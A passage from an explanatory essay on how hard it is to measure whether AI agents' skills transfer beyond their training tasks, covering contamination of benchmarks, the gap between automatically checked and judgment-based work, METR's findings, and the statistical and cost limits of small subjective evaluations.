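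The experiment also can't show that office tasks caused the improvement in programming. Before the model practised by itself, it learned to imitate 3,000 successful office runs by another model, Kimi K2.6. Kimi may have learned to check its work while training on software, then passed on the habit through these runs. During this practice, the model also earned partial credit for using tools and finishing normally on tasks where it did badly, so some of the gain may come from giving up less often. Repeating the training without the imitation stage, and again without the partial credit, would help separate these explanations.

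### When nobody outside knows the training tasks

These researchers know which tasks they added to a model's training, but people who test commercial models usually don't know what tasks were used, because companies don't publish full lists. An evaluator who calls a problem family "unseen" by a commercial model is therefore making an inference. Even Mehta and colleagues can't rule out that their open model's original training included the external benchmarks.

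New tasks don't solve this, even hidden ones like the games of ARC-AGI-3, because a developer may have trained its model on thousands of similar ones.

On MAGMA-Bench's single-robot tasks without disturbances, the specially trained Qwen3-4B completed 23 out of 34, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol completed 25. On tasks with several robots, Qwen completed only 4 out of 35, although its training included such tasks, while GPT-6.1 Sol completed 26. The single-robot results alone would have made the two models look about equally capable. GPT-6.1 Sol's similar success rates on both sets of tasks suggest a more general skill, but OpenAI may also have trained it on similar planning problems.

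Testing many families reduces the uncertainty about whether a model's skill transfers. Suppose an evaluator thinks each family has a 70% chance of having been in the model's training, independently of the others. The probability that ten families were all in training is then 0.7^10, or about 3%. If the model does well on all ten, it has very probably transferred its skill to at least one new family, though the evaluator can't tell which. The probability that all ten were in training is higher if developers all buy training tasks from the same suppliers, because a model trained on one of the families is then more likely to have been trained on the others.

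Developers could settle much of this by publishing a list of the problem families they trained on, without the tasks themselves. An independent evaluator with access to the training records could also confirm that a particular family was absent. Without such a list or check, outsiders can say at most that a model succeeds on a wide range of families that its developer probably didn't prepare it for.

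### From checked tasks to judgment

A program can check the results of nearly all the tasks so far. This makes the tasks easy to grade and suitable for reinforcement learning, which needs a reward for every attempt. Much ordinary work can't be checked this way. For example, it may take months to find out whether a research plan is worth following.

The check also helps during the task. An agent writing a kernel can compile it, time it and try again, but an agent choosing a research question has to judge its own ideas. If its judgment is poor, extra time may only lead it further in the wrong direction. This is a reason to expect that skill at programming tasks, even very long ones, will transfer less well to work without such a check.

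METR has found signs of this gap. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest tasks and reports that the model solved some difficult software tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests. But on a separate, open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered most. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) likewise finds that agents could rebuild complex programs without seeing their source code, work that would take people weeks, but were significantly weaker on challenges that required strategic judgment. Those findings drew partly on eight open-ended challenges, including working out how to imitate sunlight.

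Kinniment and colleagues included tasks of this kind in METR's November update. Newsroom America describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The arguments probably come from LMCA, a dataset that METR (2026) also used in September to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. LMCA contains more than a thousand rated conceptual arguments on subjects such as decision theory and AI safety. Arguments like these have no answer key, so a model's score depends on people's ratings. A model that judged arguments better than the raters would lose points whenever it disagreed with them. This is unlikely to explain the present results, but it will become a problem as models improve.

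Newsroom America does not report how many designs the models submitted, so the finding that none was useful is hard to interpret. If the models had submitted 10, a true success rate of up to 26% would be compatible with no successes, at 95% confidence. With 50 designs, the limit would be 6%.

This result also has to be reconciled with METR's rating of Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations. METR says models were "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Perhaps a design can meet METR's grading standard even if its staff wouldn't want to use it. If so, counting useful designs would show no progress even though the ratings improved a lot.

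An average grade can be just as hard to interpret. Suppose an agent's reports earn 80% of the marks on average, but every one leaves out something an employer would insist on. The agent has saved a lot of work if a colleague can add the missing part in an hour, but much less if the colleague has to redo the analysis to find what is missing. The average is the same in both cases, but only the first would be close to autonomy.

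### Small and subjective tests

The objection that such results rest on a few tasks and the opinions of a few graders is partly right. Suppose the difference between two models' grades varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points. With ten tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the average difference would be about ±14 points, so a 15-point lead would be barely distinguishable from zero. With 40 tasks, the interval would be about ±6 points.

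Because the grading is subjective, strict grading could explain why METR's staff found no design useful. Strictness lowers every model's score, so it doesn't explain why METR rated Opus 5.5 above the models of a year earlier, but a grader who prefers one model's writing style could produce that gap. Evaluators could address these problems by removing names from the reports, mixing in reports by employees and having at least two people grade each one. If the employees' reports often failed too, the standard would be too high.

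Cost is the main reason the tests stay small. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, having two people complete each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. For work without an automatic check, specialists also have to grade every result. If three people spent two hours on each of 120 reports, grading would take another 720 hours. Evaluators also have limited time with the models. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had access for ten business days. It received Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks but could run only a few evaluations itself.

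Agreement between different tests can partly make up for this. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI has also found its models do worse on tasks assigned by its employees than on METR's original suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares company data on internal work with time horizons estimated from benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

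Those ratios are only rough. As Moss warned, estimates of 80% horizons from METR's data may be off by a factor of ten, and employees don't choose tasks for AI at random. But even if the benchmark estimates were ten times too long, they would still be three or four times the internal figures. Three organisations with different tasks and graders have now found weaker performance on ordinary or open-ended work, so the peculiarities of one group of graders are unlikely to explain it.

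These comparisons don't show whether the missing automatic check causes the drop. Ordinary tasks also tend to have vaguer instructions and rely more on background that a newcomer wouldn't know, and some are harder. To separate these causes, researchers could pair tasks that take people equally long and need equally little background, one with an automatic check and one without. They could also give the same task to two groups of agents and let only one group run the check while working.

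Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, offers a different reply, which is that AI can be worse at some tasks and still be improving at them. Todd argues that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check, that how checkable a task is varies by degree, and that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to the rest. Todd acknowledges that research taste and conceptual reasoning may be improving more slowly than average.

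The rise in METR's ratings for designing evaluations supports this view, as do the smaller gains that Mehta and colleagues found outside their training domain. But it is an argument about future models, so it doesn't show that an agent can already work alone. Matt Putz, who works at METR, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, so evaluators can't simply leave the grading to them.
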